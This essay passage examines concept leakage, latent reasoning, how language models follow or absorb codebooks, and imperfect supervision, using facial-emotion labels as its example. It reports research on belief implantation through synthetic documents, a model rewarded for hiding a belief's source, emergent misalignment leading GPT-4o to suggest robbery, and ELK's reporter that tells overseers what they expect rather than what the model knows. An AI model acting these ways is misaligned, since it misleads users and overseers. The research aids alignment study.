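The proposed remedy adds another penalty on any part of a variable that the true concept can't predict. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty pulls the variable towards 3 when the concept is present and towards −3 when it is absent. All scowling faces would then have nearly the same value for that variable, however else they differed.

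The penalty sharply reduced accuracy on a dataset in which models had to name an object's shape from concepts that carried little information about shape. An ordinary concept bottleneck model was right 99.9% of the time, and the model with the strictest penalty was right 24.9% of the time. Both identified the concepts perfectly, so almost all the shape information the ordinary model used must have reached its answer as leakage. Accuracy fell much less where the concepts were more informative, from 77.6% to 73.5% for bird species.

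On another dataset, Almudévar and colleagues also found that the ordinary model's concept variables removed about 21% of the uncertainty about an object's orientation, which was neither a concept nor relevant to the task. A good codebook makes leaking information much less useful for prediction, but the variables may still contain information the task doesn't need.

Another way to create a real bottleneck is to round every concept to 0 or 1 and train the two steps separately, so that errors in the final answer never influence the concept values. Parisini and colleagues found essentially no leakage in such models. Rounding alone may not be enough, because if developers still train the steps together, a model with many yes-or-no concepts could, for example, mark an irrelevant movement as present only on angry faces. Makonnen and colleagues cite a 2021 paper as showing that rounded concepts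 leak less than graded ones but still leak. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) cites the same paper as showing that rounded concepts leak more. The first reading is more plausible, since rounding removes information such as the difference between 0.9 and 0.6.

### The case for leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary, though almost everyone else who writes about leakage treats it as a defect. The paper's reason is that real sets of concepts are nearly always incomplete, since expert labels are expensive and nobody can list in advance every concept a future task will need. A model that uses only the listed concepts will therefore often be wrong, and few people want to give up much accuracy for interpretability.

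His main experiment covers 200 bird species and uses 22 of the 112 concepts that would describe them fully. A model without leakage identified 48% of the birds correctly, while one with 500 additional unlabelled variables identified 73% and had about as accurate concept values.

The usual objection to leaky models is that users can't correct them reliably. Espinosa Zarlenga responds by adding a term to the training loss that measures the error in the model's answer after every concept has been set to its true value. In the toy case, all scowling faces would then have a "scowl" value of 1, so the model could distinguish anger from concentration only by storing the difference in a variable that the user doesn't overwrite. He calls leakage benign if the extra information is sufficient for the task and separate from the part of the model that a correction changes. With the new term, several leaky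 models that had hardly responded to corrections became more accurate as he supplied the true values of more concepts.

To compare how the models used their concepts, he also listed the five variables with the largest weights for each species in the leaky model and in the one without leakage. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, about as many as for two models without leakage that started from different random values. Without the additional training term, only 2.0 matched.

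This is good evidence that leakage need not make corrections useless, but weaker evidence that users can understand the model. The five largest weights don't show how much the 500 unlabelled variables contribute together, and the gain of 26 points suggests that these variables often decide the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that the concepts in a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either if they are incomplete. But those concepts do account for the model's answer, even when there are too few of them to identify the bird.

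He concedes that some leaky models lose nearly all response to corrections when concepts are missing. He also accepts that leaky variables may pick up accidental patterns that fail under new conditions, but considers this a general problem of neural networks. He hypothesizes that the extra information stays separate because networks tend to learn the simplest solution available.

The defence is also easier to accept for birds than for emotions. A bird belongs to a species whatever the annotators think, so information that improves the answer is information about the bird. The same training on emotion labels would make the model better at predicting what annotators say, and the extra information could include their prejudices.

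### Reasoning steps that the answer ignores

A concept bottleneck model has to use its concept variables because they are the only input to its second step. Models that reason before they answer usually keep access to the question and the image, so they can answer without using the intermediate steps. Researchers have tested for this in latent reasoning, in which a model feeds its internal numbers back into itself for several steps instead of writing words.

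Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, trained four language models to reason either in writing or in five latent steps. They then swapped the steps between questions, so a model answered one question after the reasoning for another. The table gives accuracy on a broad test of knowledge before and after the swap.

| Model | Written steps | Latent steps |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8% → 43.4% | 60.9% → 61.0% |
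| Llama 2 7B | 75.2% → 25.3% | 39.7% → 40.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% → 37.3% | 71.3% → 69.9% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.4% → 71.0% |

The latent steps had some influence, because between 8% and 23% of the answers changed. But accuracy hardly changed, so the steps can't have contained much that the models needed. The models had learned to reason on logic problems, and general-knowledge questions may not require such steps.

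Models that reason about images show the same pattern. In *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?*, Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) replaced the latent steps of four such models with zeros, random noise or steps from an unrelated picture, or removed them. On two tests of visual perception, each model's accuracy stayed within two points of normal under at least one uninformative replacement. Some replacements lowered accuracy more, probably because the models had never been given such input. On a third test, one model scored 73% with its own latent steps and 78% with none.

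Better steps didn't help much either. In the third test, Viveiros and colleagues supplied steps made from the correct intermediate images, which show the part of the picture that matters for the question. This raised accuracy by at most four points, and by one point or less for most models. They blame the training data, in which the intermediate images are mostly crops of a picture the model can already see, so learning to use them helps the model little.

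One experiment tested this explanation by hiding the relevant region of the picture during training, so that only the latent steps contained it. The retrained model was right 75% of the time with the correct steps and about 60% of the time with useless ones. In a second experiment, a model had to work out how a Tetris-like shape had been rotated and apply the same rotation to another shape. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The model reached 86% with correct latent steps and 25% to 30% with irrelevant ones, but only 33% with steps it generated itself, because it had learned to rely on the steps but not to produce good ones.

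A face-reading model given a latent for each action unit may therefore not use those latents. The movements are visible in the image, so a model that still receives the image can predict the emotion label without the latents. Written traces such as TAG's may have more influence, given how much damage swapped text did to the language models. Swapping traces between faces would show how much TAG's answers depend on the movements described in its traces.

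### When a model obeys a bad codebook

The toy case can also show when a model follows a wrong codebook. Suppose one of the codebook's rules is that a scowl means anger. Whether the model follows this rule depends on how much information its concept value can carry and on who labelled the faces of people who were concentrating.

| Label on concentrating scowls | Concept value | Matches the labels | Right about the people |
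|---|---|---|---|
| Not angry | Anything from 0 to 1 | 100% | 100% |
| Not angry | Only 0 or 1, trained separately | 75% | 75% |
| Angry, following the codebook | Either | 100% | 75% |

In the first row, the labels contradict the rule and the concept value can encode the difference, so the model works around the rule. In the second, the labels still contradict the rule, but the model has no way to use what it detects. In the third, the annotators followed the codebook, so leakage would not help the model predict their labels. Λ is 0 and the model looks accurate and interpretable, yet it is wrong about a quarter of the people. Low leakage can therefore mean either that a codebook is right or that the labels repeat its mistakes.

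Real datasets fall somewhere in between. In CK+, a clip kept its emotion label only if it fit the dataset's table, so departing from the table would do little to improve the predictions of a model trained on those labels. AffectNet's annotators chose emotion words without coding any movements, so its labels can disagree with the lists more. Snoek and colleagues found that published lists predicted people's choices much less well than was possible. Their animated faces differed only in their action units, so much of that gap came from the rules linking movements to emotions. A model that could learn its own rules might close some of it without leakage, whereas a model tied to one of the lists could improve its predictions by distorting its action units.

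Penalties like FACR's can force an answer to depend on the listed latents, but they don't prevent those latents from carrying other information. This may partly explain why FACR recognized expressions about as well with a scrambled graph. Its answers could have depended on the latents the graph listed, while those latents, though named after action units, carried other information that helped it recognize expressions.

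When a model carries information that the codebook's categories leave out, its predictions move closer to the annotators' labels, which may or may not bring them closer to the truth. Suppose annotators call scowling men angry more often than scowling women with the same expression. A model whose only concept is the scowl could match those labels better by giving men slightly higher scowl values. A user who checked the values would see only that the men seemed to scowl a little more.

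## Whether a model believes a codebook or only applies it

A model can label every face as its codebook requires without treating the codebook as true, just as a historian of medicine can sort patients by the four humours without believing that any patient has too much black bile. After training on an emotion codebook, a model may apply the categories when a user asks for them, attribute them to the psychologists who accept them, or rely on them in tasks that don't mention the codebook. The same model may do more than one of these, depending on the prompt.

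The woman with the lowered brow and pressed lips is a convenient test case for a model trained on Darwin's list. Her face comes closest to anger on that list but to sadness on the list by Jack and colleagues.

| Result | Test | Telling answer |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the list | Ask which emotion fits her face best on Darwin's list, then on the other list | Anger on the first, sadness on the second |
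| Attributes the list | Show the photograph, mention no list and ask what she feels | Darwin linked this expression to anger, but psychologists dispute such links |
| Relies on the list | Ask for a program that alerts railway staff to angry passengers | A program that sends an alert for every lowered brow |

Relying on the list does the most harm if the list is wrong. Because few people are angry at any moment, most of the program's alerts would probably be false. A model that only applies the list might look for other evidence, such as shouting.

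### Definitions or familiar names

It is hard to establish that a model applies a codebook at all. If the codebook's name for a category is an everyday word such as "anger", a model can reach the right answer from either the written rule or the word's usual meaning. Political scientists face the same problem with words like "protest". Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, point out that one codebook counts rallies in support of a person as protests and another excludes them. A model that relied only on the usual meaning of "protest" could score fairly well on both without following either.

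Halterman and Keith tested two small open models by replacing the category names with neutral ones such as LABEL_1, and then by swapping the names among the definitions. Both changes lowered the models' scores. They also added a note that a category does not apply to documents about elephants, and inserted a sentence about elephants into some of the documents. The answer should change only when both the note and the sentence are present, but the models did poorly on this test. One model did better with category names alone than with names and definitions.

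Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, repeated the swap on 1,000 documents from each of three datasets, using ten rearrangements. They also distinguished failures where the model kept the category that was correct under the original codebook from failures where it chose one that fits neither version. These are the results for Mistral-7B, an open model.

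| Documents | New definition | Original category | Neither | Unusable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of US protests | 11% | 56% | 32% | 1% |
| Reports of violence in Pakistan | 13% | 21% | 65% | 1% |
| Sentences from party manifestos | 3% | 30% | 58% | 9% |

The model rarely followed the new definitions, but it didn't simply ignore them, since most of its answers on two of the datasets fit neither version. This was partly because the tasks are hard for the model even with the original codebook, where its weighted F1 for the reports from Pakistan was only 0.55. Some entries also refer to other categories by name, and Mishra and colleagues left the text of the entries unchanged, which may have added to the confusion. In a smaller test with one rearrangement, a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, followed the new definitions 24.5% of the time on the first two datasets and never on the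 manifestos.

Training on human labels made the models more accurate but generally no better at following definitions. Mishra and colleagues trained two models on each dataset and repeated the definition swap. Agreement with the original categories rose in all six cases, by 5 to 29 percentage points, while adherence to the swapped definitions rose reliably in only one, by 2 points. Labelled examples in the prompt had more influence. When the examples were labelled according to the swapped definitions instead of the original ones, F1 under the swapped definitions rose by 0.11 to 0.40.

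Older evidence suggests that emotion words have a similar pull. In *The Strong Pull of Prior Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues (2024) gave models labelled examples and asked them to label the emotions in tweets and Reddit comments. They then repeated the task with random labels on the examples to see how the models would answer without useful guidance. The answers given with correct examples were closer to these uninformed answers than to the dataset's labels, especially for larger models. The largest open model tested was Llama 2 70B, so the effect may be different in current models.

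Definitions matter more when they only stretch a familiar concept. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) asked nine models to find toxic comments using definitions borrowed from other datasets. The models flagged too few comments, by 7 to 12 percentage points, when the definition was narrow and required an attack on a group, and too many, by 9 to 13 points, when it was broad. Their average stated confidence was between 85% and 91% whichever definition they had, so a user could not have used confidence to spot a wrong definition. One of the wrong definitions gave slightly higher accuracy than the right one (82.6% against 82.0%).

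The experiments suggest that a definition in a prompt can move the boundary of a familiar concept but can seldom make a model use that concept's name for a different concept. If this also holds for faces, a strict definition of anger would make a model call fewer scowling people angry. But a definition based on raised lip corners would mostly confuse the model unless developers enforced it in training, as FACR's developers did with the scrambled graph.

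Small changes in a codebook's presentation also affect how a model applies it. When He and colleagues reversed the order of the entries in their most detailed codebook, 21% of the answers changed, although accuracy stayed almost the same. The order would not matter to a coder who had learned the definitions.

### The student and the tutor

Even if training teaches a model a mistaken rule, the model may still be able to answer correctly. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, using school algebra because its correct answers are not in dispute. A common mistake is to multiply only the first term in a bracket, which turns 2(x + 3) = 10 into 2x + 3 = 10 and gives x = 3.5 instead of 2.

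The researchers first trained three small models until they solved at least 90% of the problems. They then trained each model in two ways, using worked solutions that contained mistakes. As a "student", a model had to reproduce one misconception and still solve the kinds of problem that the misconception didn't apply to. As a "tutor", it had to reproduce ten misconceptions and still solve every kind of problem correctly when asked to.

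The better the student reproduced its one mistake, the worse it became at solving algebra problems correctly, including those to which the mistake did not apply. Adding one correct solution to its training for every four faulty ones often restored most of the lost accuracy. The tutor did not need these added solutions, since its accuracy rose from 93% to 98% as it learned the ten mistakes. Seeing several mistakes may have made it easier to distinguish faulty reasoning from sound reasoning. But 80 examples of each mistake were too few for the tutor, which could then reliably reproduce only one of the ten.

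A model trained on a single list of expressions may resemble the student, and one trained on several conflicting lists may be closer to the tutor. It is encouraging that the tutor learned to apply mistaken rules without relying on them, but Liu and colleagues did not test whether it would attribute the mistakes to pupils. The comparison is also limited because developers can add as many correct solutions as they want to algebra training data, but they cannot add photographs of scowling people whose emotions are known for certain.

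Both models needed training on the intermediate steps. When Liu and colleagues trained them on wrong final answers alone, the models reproduced the mistakes less than 30% of the time, however many examples were used. An answer of 3.5 doesn't show where the pupil went wrong. Labels alone may be enough for faces, as POSTER's accuracy suggests, because a single rule can link a few movements to an emotion. But traces such as TAG's and Facial-R1's also train a model to state the rule, and because they give only one interpretation per face, they are more like the student's training than the tutor's.

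### How deep an implanted belief goes

Researchers have measured belief more directly by training models on statements known to be false. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) mainly studies synthetic document finetuning. In this method, a language model writes thousands of articles, textbook passages and other documents set in a world where, for instance, cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 such documents, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. For comparison, they put the same false claim in the prompt of another copy of the model.

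They used three measures of how deeply a model believes an implanted fact. Generality is whether the model uses the fact in other tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance costs. Robustness is whether the model keeps the belief when challenged, for example in a four-turn debate with another model or by a warning that its recent training included something false. For the third measure, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish true statements from false ones using the model's internal activity, then applied it to the implanted fact.

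The prompted model often used false facts in other tasks but tended to abandon them when challenged. The model trained on documents usually kept them, unless they contradicted basic knowledge. One copy, trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law, used that law to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. So a model can believe something by one measure and not by another. In a separate experiment, asking a reasoning model to think critically for longer didn't consistently weaken its implanted beliefs.

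A stricter probe could still distinguish most implanted facts from real knowledge, but it missed the most plausible ones, such as invented news from after the model's original training. The claim that a lowered brow and pressed lips show anger is also plausible, and many people already believe something like it, so it would probably be easy to implant deeply. The analogy is uncertain, though, because Slocum and colleagues tested isolated facts, and a codebook is a system of connected claims.

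Two of their measures also need adjusting for a disputed claim. A model should become less confident when someone challenges it with good evidence against the prototypes, and this wouldn't mean that its earlier belief was shallow. A fair test would include both weak and strong objections. A model that relies on Darwin's list might hold firm when a user merely insists that the list is wrong, but it should reconsider when it learns how seldom people make the expected face when they feel an emotion. The probe was trained on statements that are clearly true or false, so it has no category for disputed claims and may classify one as true or false for reasons unrelated to the dispute.

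A newer experiment, reported in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026), comes closer to separating attribution from reliance. Sutradhar and Roger tried to make a single model believe any statement placed in a marked part of its prompt. They counted a response as belief only if the model acted on the statement and never gave the prompt as its source, even in its reasoning. Before training, Qwen3-8B sometimes went along with a false statement but almost always mentioned that it came from the prompt. Training it on documents about 10,000 other false facts raised the rate of belief in new ones from 9% to 86% on simple questions. The rate was lower when users pushed back.

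Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for not mentioning the source. This raised the rate further on some tests, but they warn that it also made the measure harder to trust, because they had trained the model on something very close to it. A second check, which looked for words such as "false" in the model's internal activity, found little sign that the model was treating the statements as false.

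Facial-R1's training traces were not allowed to contain words of doubt, which poses a similar problem. If the model calls the woman angry without expressing doubt, it may only have learned a style. Tests of what the model does, such as the railway program, would be more informative than tests that look for doubt in its wording.

### The emotion categories that are already there

A language model has some internal representation of emotions before anyone gives it a codebook, because it needs one to predict what people in stories and conversations will say. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for these representations in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. For each word, they averaged the model's internal activity over the stories and subtracted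 the average over all emotions, which gave them a vector, a direction in the space of internal activity.

The vector for "angry" became active when a user complained that a coworker had taken credit for her work, although she didn't use the word. Vector activity also changed when the researchers changed only a number in a prompt, such as the dose of a painkiller, so the vectors seem to depend on meaning rather than vocabulary. The vectors also influence behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and gave each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used in chess. Adding the vector for "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. The researchers stress that this does not mean the model feels anything.

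Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, studied smaller open models. They used neutral sentences that had been rewritten to express various emotions, and found a small set of directions that captured most of the differences in the models' internal activity. They compared these with the directions for eight collections of human writing, including Hindi short stories and old German plays. The directions for each emotion were similar across collections, with an average cosine between 0.83 and 0.94. But classifiers that used only this shared space identified the labelled emotion 39% to 47% of the time on average, so much of what distinguishes the labels lies outside it or is hard to extract.

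Reichman and colleagues call the shared space universal, and it may be within these models, but this doesn't settle whether people everywhere have the same emotions. A single model learned all the languages together, so it could have organized them around the same categories. The human-written texts also came with emotion labels that annotators had chosen from lists.

Neither study shows which categories a model would form if nobody suggested any. The researchers supplied the emotion words, much as Ekman and Friesen's stories supplied categories to the Fore. In an experiment closer to the Himba sorting task, researchers would record a model's internal activity as it read thousands of descriptions of situations, none containing emotion words. They would then group the recordings by similarity and check whether any group corresponds to anger. The groups might instead reflect how pleasant the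 situations are, or what people are likely to do next.

The vectors could still help distinguish a model that relies on a codebook from one that only applies it. Suppose a text describes the woman's lowered brow and pressed lips as she reads small print. If codebook training makes the "angry" vector more active here, the model has connected her expression to its general concept of anger, which also influences other behaviour. If training changes only the label the model gives when asked, the model may have learned just a coding rule. Researchers would also need to suppress the vector and check whether the model's answers change, since activity alone doesn't show that the model uses the vector.

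### Can a narrow error spread?

Training a model on errors in one subject can lead it to give harmful answers in unrelated ones, an effect called emergent misalignment. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), researchers trained GPT-4o on incorrect car maintenance advice and then asked it for ten quick ways to make money. Its first suggestions were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money. Training on wrong answers in several other fields had similar effects, but training on correct answers did not.

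The researchers traced much of the effect to one latent in GPT-4o, which responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters. Training on wrong answers made it more active. Amplifying it caused bad behaviour in the original model, and suppressing it reduced bad behaviour in the retrained ones. OpenAI suggests asking what sort of person would excel at the training task and how that person would behave elsewhere. In one model trained on insecure code, training on only 120 examples of secure code reduced measured misalignment to zero.

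By this reasoning, a disputed codebook should have milder effects. Someone who gives dangerous advice about brakes is probably careless or malicious, but someone who writes that pressed lips show anger may be a conscientious psychologist. A model trained on such statements should be unlikely to recommend bank robbery. It might instead adopt other opinions that often accompany the codebook, such as the belief that expressions mean the same thing everywhere or that software can read feelings from a face. The example of the algebra student suggests that the model might also apply the rule itself too widely, taking any lowered brow in a novel as a sign of anger, even when the character is threading a needle.

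OpenAI's experiments compared correct answers with incorrect ones and did not include disputed claims, so they did not test these predictions. The predictions may fail if the model has already learned that the claim is disputed. In that case, developers who reward it for stating the claim with complete confidence may be teaching it something closer to misleading people than to holding a theory.

### A test with two conflicting lists

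None of these experiments trained a model on a disputed taxonomy and then tested whether the model applied it, attributed it or relied on it. Such a test would have to account for what the model had already learned. Ordinary text often links scowls with anger, so a model might write the railway program badly without ever having seen a codebook.

Researchers could get around this by training copies of one model on lists that disagree. One copy would learn from traces that follow Darwin's list, and another from traces about the same photographs that follow the list by Jack and colleagues. Both would then do tasks that mention neither list, such as writing the railway program or advising a manager about a colleague with a lowered brow and pressed lips. A simple measure of reliance is

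reliance = share of tasks in which the Darwin copy treats the face as angry − the same share for the other copy

Suppose the Darwin copy treats the face as angry in 70% of tasks and the other copy does so in 30%. Reliance is then 40 percentage points. If both copies treat it as angry in 60% of tasks, reliance is zero, and the 60% probably comes from the model's earlier training. The result doesn't depend on which list is right, so measuring it doesn't require knowing what the woman felt.

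A third copy could learn both lists from traces that name the source, as in "on Darwin's list, this is closest to anger". A fourth would learn only to describe action units. If the third copy can apply either list on request but does the unrelated tasks much like the fourth, naming the source has probably kept it from relying on either list. The researchers should repeat the training from many random starting points. They should also avoid rewarding confident wording during training, because otherwise they could not tell whether a copy that never mentions the dispute relies on its list or has only learned not to express doubt.

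## What a supervisor can teach when its own concepts are wrong

The test with two conflicting lists would show how training had changed a model's behaviour. A supervisor usually also wants the model to report what it has inferred about the woman with the lowered brow and pressed lips. Training a model to do this is hard even when everyone agrees on what the words mean.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain the difficulty with an imaginary AI that guards a diamond. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people approve the plans whose predicted pictures look good. If a plan lets a thief swap the diamond for a fake, the picture still looks good, although the AI had to represent the swap to predict that picture. The researchers therefore want to train a "reporter", an added part of the model that answers questions such as whether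 the diamond is still in the room. But they have to train it on people's answers, which people can be sure of only in simple cases.

### Translating or predicting the expert

The reporter may learn to be a direct translator, which looks up what the model has inferred and puts it into human terms, or a human simulator, which predicts what a person would say after seeing the same footage.

Suppose a model has watched the woman pick up a medicine leaflet with very small print, while an expert sees only a close-up of her face.

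| Person | What the model has worked out | Expert's label | Translator | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man shouting at a referee | Angry | Angry | Angry | Angry |
| Girl greeting a friend | Not angry | Not angry | Not angry | Not angry |
| Woman with the leaflet | Not angry | Angry | Not angry | Angry |

If the training data contain only people like the first two, both reporters match every label, so the labels favour neither. If the data include people like the woman, the translator is penalised for correct answers. With 1,000 labelled faces, ten of them like hers, the translator would match 990 labels and the simulator would match all 1,000. Christiano and colleagues point out that any mistake in the labels favours the simulator.

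The Alignment Research Center mostly set supervisors' mistakes aside, because it couldn't find a method that reliably produces a translator, which reports what the AI knows, rather than a simulator, which predicts what a person would say, even from perfect labels. One idea was to penalize complexity, since a simulator needs a whole model of how people think, whereas a translator only needs to find the relevant internal variables. But if the AI's picture of the world is very large and unlike ours, finding and converting those variables may be more complicated than modeling a person. *ELK prize results* discusses another idea, which is to reward systems whose answers vary more. Two women can look identical in close-up although one is angry and the other is reading, and only a translator can tell them apart, so its answers should vary more. But a simulator can vary its answers too, by using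 the model's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the explanations that fit the footage.

Christiano and colleagues suggest handling mistaken labels by counting an answer as wrong only when a person is confident that it is, having a second AI point out how the person might be mistaken, and rechecking the labels that influence the reporter most. They estimate that a reporter that needs 10,000 examples could tolerate an error rate well below 1 in 10,000. These remedies suit occasional mistakes, but an expert who follows a list makes the same mistake with every such face and is confident each time, so no single label stands out. The second AI could object that people also lower their brows to read, but an expert who trusts the list may not be persuaded.

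### When there may be nothing to translate

Christiano and colleagues deliberately limit themselves to questions whose meaning nobody disputes, such as whether a diamond is in a room. They call this the "narrow" version of the problem. The AI may still represent the world very differently from people, for example as constantly changing physical fields. If someone asks it whether this is the chair she sat on a minute ago, it should still answer yes. The chair's persistence explains why it looks the same, so the question has a right answer even if the AI has no variable for chairs.

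The researchers also consider a concept from a false theory. Suppose people believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, while the AI knows about viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the researchers would want the AI to say that miasma was present, because people use that word to explain a pattern that has a real cause. If a bioterrorist had poisoned the guests, the AI should say that there was no miasma. But the researchers don't think such cases have clear answers, and they call this a "philosophical rather than ML problem".

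A disputed emotion category may be in a worse position than miasma. If scowls at a rude driver, a broken printer and a cheating opponent have a common cause, a translator could report that cause, even if the codebook describes it badly. But Barrett and colleagues describe a view on which instances of anger may share little besides the word, and "the expression of anger" would then have no correct translation. Training would still produce a reporter, because a large model has so many internal variables that some combination of them will fit almost any set of labels. A good fit therefore wouldn't show that the category refers to anything. Developers who train on easy cases and hope for correct answers on hard ones rely on what a comment on *implications of automated ontology identification* calls the assumption of a true decision boundary.

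A model can still predict the expert's label. A coder who had to pick the closest emotion on Darwin's list would call the woman's face angry, and the model can be right or wrong about that. For a disputed category, the simulator may be the only reporter with a well-defined task, although Christiano and colleagues want to avoid it. It does no harm as long as its answer is labeled as a prediction about experts and identifies which experts. Experts often disagree, so the best answer for a group may be a distribution, such as 60% anger and 40% other labels. A translator could still answer questions that don't depend on the category, such as whether someone has just insulted the woman or she is about to raise her voice.

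### Would another mind have the same concept?

The essay *[ASoT] Some thoughts on human abstractions* gives a reason to expect simulators even for ordinary concepts such as "tree". People can mistake a convincing fake for a tree, and they then treat it as one. A model that predicts what people say and do therefore benefits from learning how people classify trees, mistakes included. It benefits much less from learning what is "actually" a tree. That concept might be whatever people would settle on after studying enough biology, but they might never agree, or might agree on something wrong, so the concept may not be well defined.

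The argument seems even stronger for emotions, because no textbook settles which faces are angry. To predict how a manager will react to the woman's scowl, a model has to predict how he will interpret it, and her actual state hardly matters. But her state matters a great deal for predicting what she will do next. If she is angry, she may slam the door, and if she is reading, she will probably turn the leaflet over. Training on long videos of people therefore rewards a model for distinguishing the two states, whether or not it has a word for either. Training on still photographs with emotion labels does not, because the model only has to predict the annotator's labels.

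The opposing hope is that good abstractions are useful to any mind that has to predict the same world, so different minds will develop similar ones. AI safety researchers call this the natural abstraction hypothesis. Wentworth (2024) writes in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* that if the hypothesis is broadly true, most human concepts can be translated faithfully into a strong AI's terms, and many approaches to alignment remain possible. If it fails badly, he expects nearly all of those approaches to fail. He gives about a 10% to 20% chance that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, is right to reject the hypothesis.

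Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the answer depends on the concept. He wouldn't be surprised if an AI had distinct thoughts about electrons, but he expects much larger differences in what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that draws them. His example is "easy to understand", which may have no counterpart in an AI that doesn't experience effort. Another commenter objected that a model has to represent people's values in some form to predict people well, because those values affect what they do.

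Facial movements are more like electrons, since a lowered brow is a visible event no matter who describes it. Anger is harder to place because its boundary may depend on human bodies and languages, yet whatever distinguishes the woman who slams the door from the one who turns the leaflet over is useful for prediction. The hypothesis that different minds converge on good abstractions also gives little support to a bad codebook. If it is true, a model with enough varied data might find categories that differ from the expert's list, and the expert would then mark its answers as wrong.

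### Ratings from people who misjudge what they see

A supervisor's mistaken feedback can still be useful if developers know what the supervisor believed. In an early experiment at OpenAI, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball, and they sometimes gave the hand a good rating when it was only in front of the ball. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes treating such a rating as praise for grasping the ball, which is what the people thought they saw.

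In their theory, a person values an event by its features:

value = sum of (true amount of each feature × its weight)

rating = sum of (amount the person believes is present × its weight)

The weights are the person's values, which the developers want to learn. Suppose a supervisor rates videos of an AI tutor and gives weight to three features: continuing even though the pupil is angry (−3), continuing even though the pupil is confused (−2) and finishing the lesson (+4). The lists below give the features in that order.

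| Video | True features | Believed features | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm pupil | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 4 |
| Angry pupil | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| Confused pupil with a lowered brow | 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |

A developer who took the last rating at face value would conclude that carrying on with a confused pupil lowers the rating by 3 points. One who knew that the supervisor mistook the pupil for an angry one would attribute the rating to anger. This avoids the error but leaves the weight for confusion unknown, because the second number is 0 in every list of believed features. Weights of −2, 0 and +10 fit the ratings equally well.

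Suppose we add a video of a pupil who says he is lost. The supervisor recognizes his confusion and rates the video 2, so the weight must be 2 − 4 = −2. The developer can also correct the earlier video's rating from 1 to 2, even though the supervisor still misreads that pupil's face. In general, the ratings determine the supervisor's values if the true features of every possible event are a weighted sum of feature lists that the supervisor believed on some occasion. Prior knowledge about the weights can sometimes supply what the ratings leave undetermined.

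The supervisor can therefore be wrong about many videos, but she has to recognize each feature that matters in at least some of them. Lang and Forré illustrate this with a programmer who never notices security holes in the code he rates. A system inferring his values could conclude that he likes security holes, because his ratings don't contradict this. One code sample in which he does notice a hole removes the ambiguity.

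A codebook with only the six basic emotions could have the same effect as the programmer's blind spot. If the supervisor puts every puzzled face under one of the six, she believes the number for confusion is always 0, and more ratings won't help. If confusion plays no part in her thinking, it isn't on the list of features. The recovered values then count as correct under the theory, which defines them by what this supervisor cares about.

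The theory is also limited because it assumes that ratings are exact numbers, that features simply add up and that the developer knows what the person believed. Lang and Forré relax the last assumption by allowing a richer set of features, as long as the person's own features and beliefs are weighted sums of them. They suggest using a large AI model's internal variables as these features, perhaps prompting the model to think like a typical human evaluator, but they haven't tested this.

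A disputed category raises a more basic problem, because the theory requires a true amount of anger to compare with the amount the supervisor believes is there. If "angry" only means what this supervisor would call angry, the two amounts are the same by definition, so she can never be mistaken and there is nothing to correct.

### Which mistakes a stronger student copies

Researchers also study imperfect supervision by training a capable model, the student, on labels from a less capable one, the teacher. The teacher stands in for people who may one day supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Burns and colleagues, who introduced this setup, found that students often outperform their teachers, an effect called weak-to-strong generalization.

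Part of the explanation is that a student learns the average label for similar faces. Averaging cancels annotators' random slips, even if each face has only one label, but it doesn't remove an error that all annotators share. If the woman's true score is 0 and a codebook adds 6 points for a lowered brow and pressed lips, individual scores might range from 4 to 8, and a well-trained student would predict 6. The student would predict the next annotator's score better than most annotators could, but its prediction would still be 6 points too high.

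This averaging requires enough labels. In a simulation in *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025), a student trained on 75 labels from a weaker model learned them perfectly and did about as well as that model on new examples. With 2,000 labels, it did better. The weaker model had itself learned from 5,000 correct labels, so nobody had taught it a false rule.

A student doesn't necessarily copy every systematic error. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove for a simple class of students that they inherit only the errors they are able to represent. The student's own limitations add a further error, so that

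student's error = error it would make even with correct labels + the part of the teacher's error it can represent

where each term is an average squared error. In one of their examples, the teachers' average squared error is 5 in both of two situations, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The only difference is whether the student can represent the larger part of the teachers' error.

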